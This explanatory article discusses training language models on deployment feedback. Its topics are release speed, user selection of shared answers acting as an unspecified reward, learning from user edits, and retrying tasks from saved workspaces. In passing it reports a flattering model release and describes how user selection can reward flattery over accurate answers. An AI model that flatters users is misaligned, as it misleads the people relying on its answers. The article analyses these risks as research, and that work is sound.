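New conversations also contain the current model's habits. In one of Meta's experiments, the reward model could not detect emojis, yet the average number per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the model imitating the style of the conversation histories in its prompts. Retraining quickly on new conversations can reinforce such habits before anyone has decided whether they are desirable.

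The main argument for few releases is that some faults take longer to appear than a fast loop allows. OpenAI needed about three days to conclude that HH was a mistake, and a five-hour loop could have released 14 more versions in that time, each trained on people's reactions to the flattering one before it. Small losses could also accumulate. If each release made the model 0.1 per cent worse, which no quick test would detect, it would be almost 10 per cent worse after 100 releases, or three weeks. To keep the chance of wrongly passing any release in a year to 5 per cent, with 1,750 releases, each test could have only about a 0.003 per cent chance of a wrong pass.

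Whether this is too much risk depends on the product, because the costs differ.

| | Cursor's Composer | A general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a release | Mostly computation and automatic tests | Also expert testing and a live trial |
| Waiting for the next release | Data go out of date and improvements arrive late | The same, though a month's delay may be tolerable |
| Noticing a fault | Code fails to run, or the programmer rejects it | Flattery or bad personal advice may feel helpful |
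| Undoing the damage | The programmer can usually restore the old code | Nobody can take back advice that someone has followed |

Some of Composer's faults belong in the right-hand column. For example, a subtle security hole may stay in a customer's product for years, and users' reactions in the first hour would not reveal it. The balance may also shift as coding agents take on longer tasks. Composer now gets feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future users to check in only every few hours or less often. Each cycle would then provide less feedback to learn from, though that feedback should be clearer because it would concern a finished piece of work.

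A developer could also update the model frequently for a small, informed group and release it to everyone else only after slower checks. This would keep the data fresh and limit how many people use a bad version. But a small group might not supply enough data, since Jackson and colleagues need large batches to distinguish any progress from noise.

### Selection by users as an implicit reward

A company can train on its users' preferences without intending to. The chatbot answers people post online are mostly ones that worked, and the company trains its next model on web text that includes them. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) that over successive releases this amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody specified.

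The proof is short. Suppose a model writes $N$ answers and $N_+$ of them are valid. If valid answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the estimated REINFORCE update is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i \mid x_i) = \frac{N_+}{N}\left[\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\nabla\log\pi(y_i \mid x_i)\right].$$

The bracketed term is the update from ordinary imitation of the valid answers. If 100 of 1,000 answers are valid, the REINFORCE update has the same direction as the imitation update but is a tenth as large.

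The same algebra applies when people share only some of the good answers, with the probability of sharing in place of $R$. If users posted 2 per cent of flattering answers and 1 per cent of blunt, accurate ones, the next model would train as though flattery earned twice the reward. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a reward could work against safety training, and developers can't inspect it the way they can inspect a reward model.

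They tested the idea on planning puzzles, where a program instead of users decided which solutions were valid. Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, attempted 1,000 tasks in each of three domains: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers and the box-pushing game Sokoban. After each generation, they trained a new model on the valid solutions collected so far. The table shows the number of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

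| | Original model | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52.0 | 109.6 | 132.0 | 154.0 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 201.0 | 205.6 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 72.6 | 96.6 |
| Blocks, no selection | 52.0 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 79.3 |

Training on everything, valid or not, also helped a little, perhaps because the model learned the required format. Selecting only valid solutions nearly doubled the final result, using 356 solutions instead of 4,017. Later generations also found longer plans, up to about 35 steps for block tasks, while the original model rarely got past 20. The models were trained and tested on the same tasks, but memorisation doesn't explain the gains, because the fifth generation solved only about 154 block tasks after training on solutions to 356.

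The experiments don't quite meet the proof's conditions. The exact match with REINFORCE requires answers from the model being updated, so it holds only for the first training step on a new batch. In the experiments, each generation started again from the original Qwen model and trained on solutions from all earlier generations. A second result covers old data by weighting each old answer according to how likely the old and current models were to write it. The derivation omits a constant, the ratio of the two models' success rates, which changes the total weight of the old data but not the form of the result.

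The selection rule also differed. Corrêa and colleagues kept only the shortest valid plan for each task, which worked better than keeping several. Whether an answer counted therefore depended on what other generations had found, which a fixed reward of 0 or 1 can't express. The proof explains why selection pushes a model towards whatever people select, but the measured gains came from a somewhat different procedure. On the real web, selected answers are also mixed with a great deal of other text, which would weaken the effect by an unknown amount.

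### Learning from edits and from a single judgement

When someone corrects an email that a model drafted, the correction gives a developer more information than a thumbs-down. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that the developer can use it in three ways: as an example to imitate, as a preference for the edited version over the draft, or as a penalty equal to the amount of editing.

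Imitating users' edited drafts works well if those drafts are often close to ideal, but if users fix only the worst faults, the model learns to write half-corrected drafts. Learning from preferences avoids this because it requires only that the edit improves the draft, but it needs data that cover the relevant alternatives. Learning from cost also needs good coverage, as well as a cost that is simple enough to learn.

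The researchers tested the first two with simulated users who had hidden style preferences. "Thorough" editors applied all of their preferences when editing a draft, and "light" editors applied only some. The researchers also tried combining the two, either by training a single model on both objectives or by keeping several trained models and using a bandit algorithm to choose among them during use, based on how much users edit. The table shows the average amount of editing relative to draft length over 200 new tasks. The editors at test time were always thorough.

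| | Summaries, thorough training edits | Summaries, light training edits | Emails, thorough training edits | Emails, light training edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit over models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

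Imitation gained almost nothing from light edits of summaries, as the theory predicts. The two combinations performed about equally well in their worst case. The bandit suits a cautious developer better, because reviewers can check every model before deployment and none is retrained during it. But all these methods treat an unedited draft as perfect, so they count an error that the user overlooks as a success.

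Edits and ratings are also limited because the user sees one result and moves on. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, studied assistants that work with files and get one judgement per task. If the only attempt was poor, the judgement shows that it was poor but not what a better attempt would look like. Their method saves a copy of the workspace before the task and later makes seven more attempts in private copies. A frozen version of the original model scores these attempts against criteria drawn from the task, the live attempt and the user's feedback, and the assistant trains on the scores.

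Extra attempts help if the improvements they produce are larger than the scoring errors. Suppose one attempt is worth 0.4 on average and the best of seven is worth 0.7. If the scores are off by at most 0.1, apart from any error common to all seven, choosing the highest-scoring attempt still gains at least $0.3 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.1$.

Over 1,800 research tasks, the method raised the average score of a small version of Google's Gemma 4 by 10.7 points over what it would have scored without learning. Training on the live attempts alone raised it by 5.6 points. On 2,000 office tasks, the method raised the score by 4.5 points, while training on the live attempts alone lowered it by 0.4. The method still beat the original model in a short test with mostly misleading feedback. All the feedback came from a simulated user who checked the work against a detailed list of criteria, which is more than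 most people would do.

Retrying a task from its starting point lets a developer do some exploration without exposing anyone to the extra attempts, but it works only where software can restore that starting point. Software can restore a folder of spreadsheets from a copy, but it can't return an upset person to their earlier state, so the developer can't observe how that person would have responded to a different reply.
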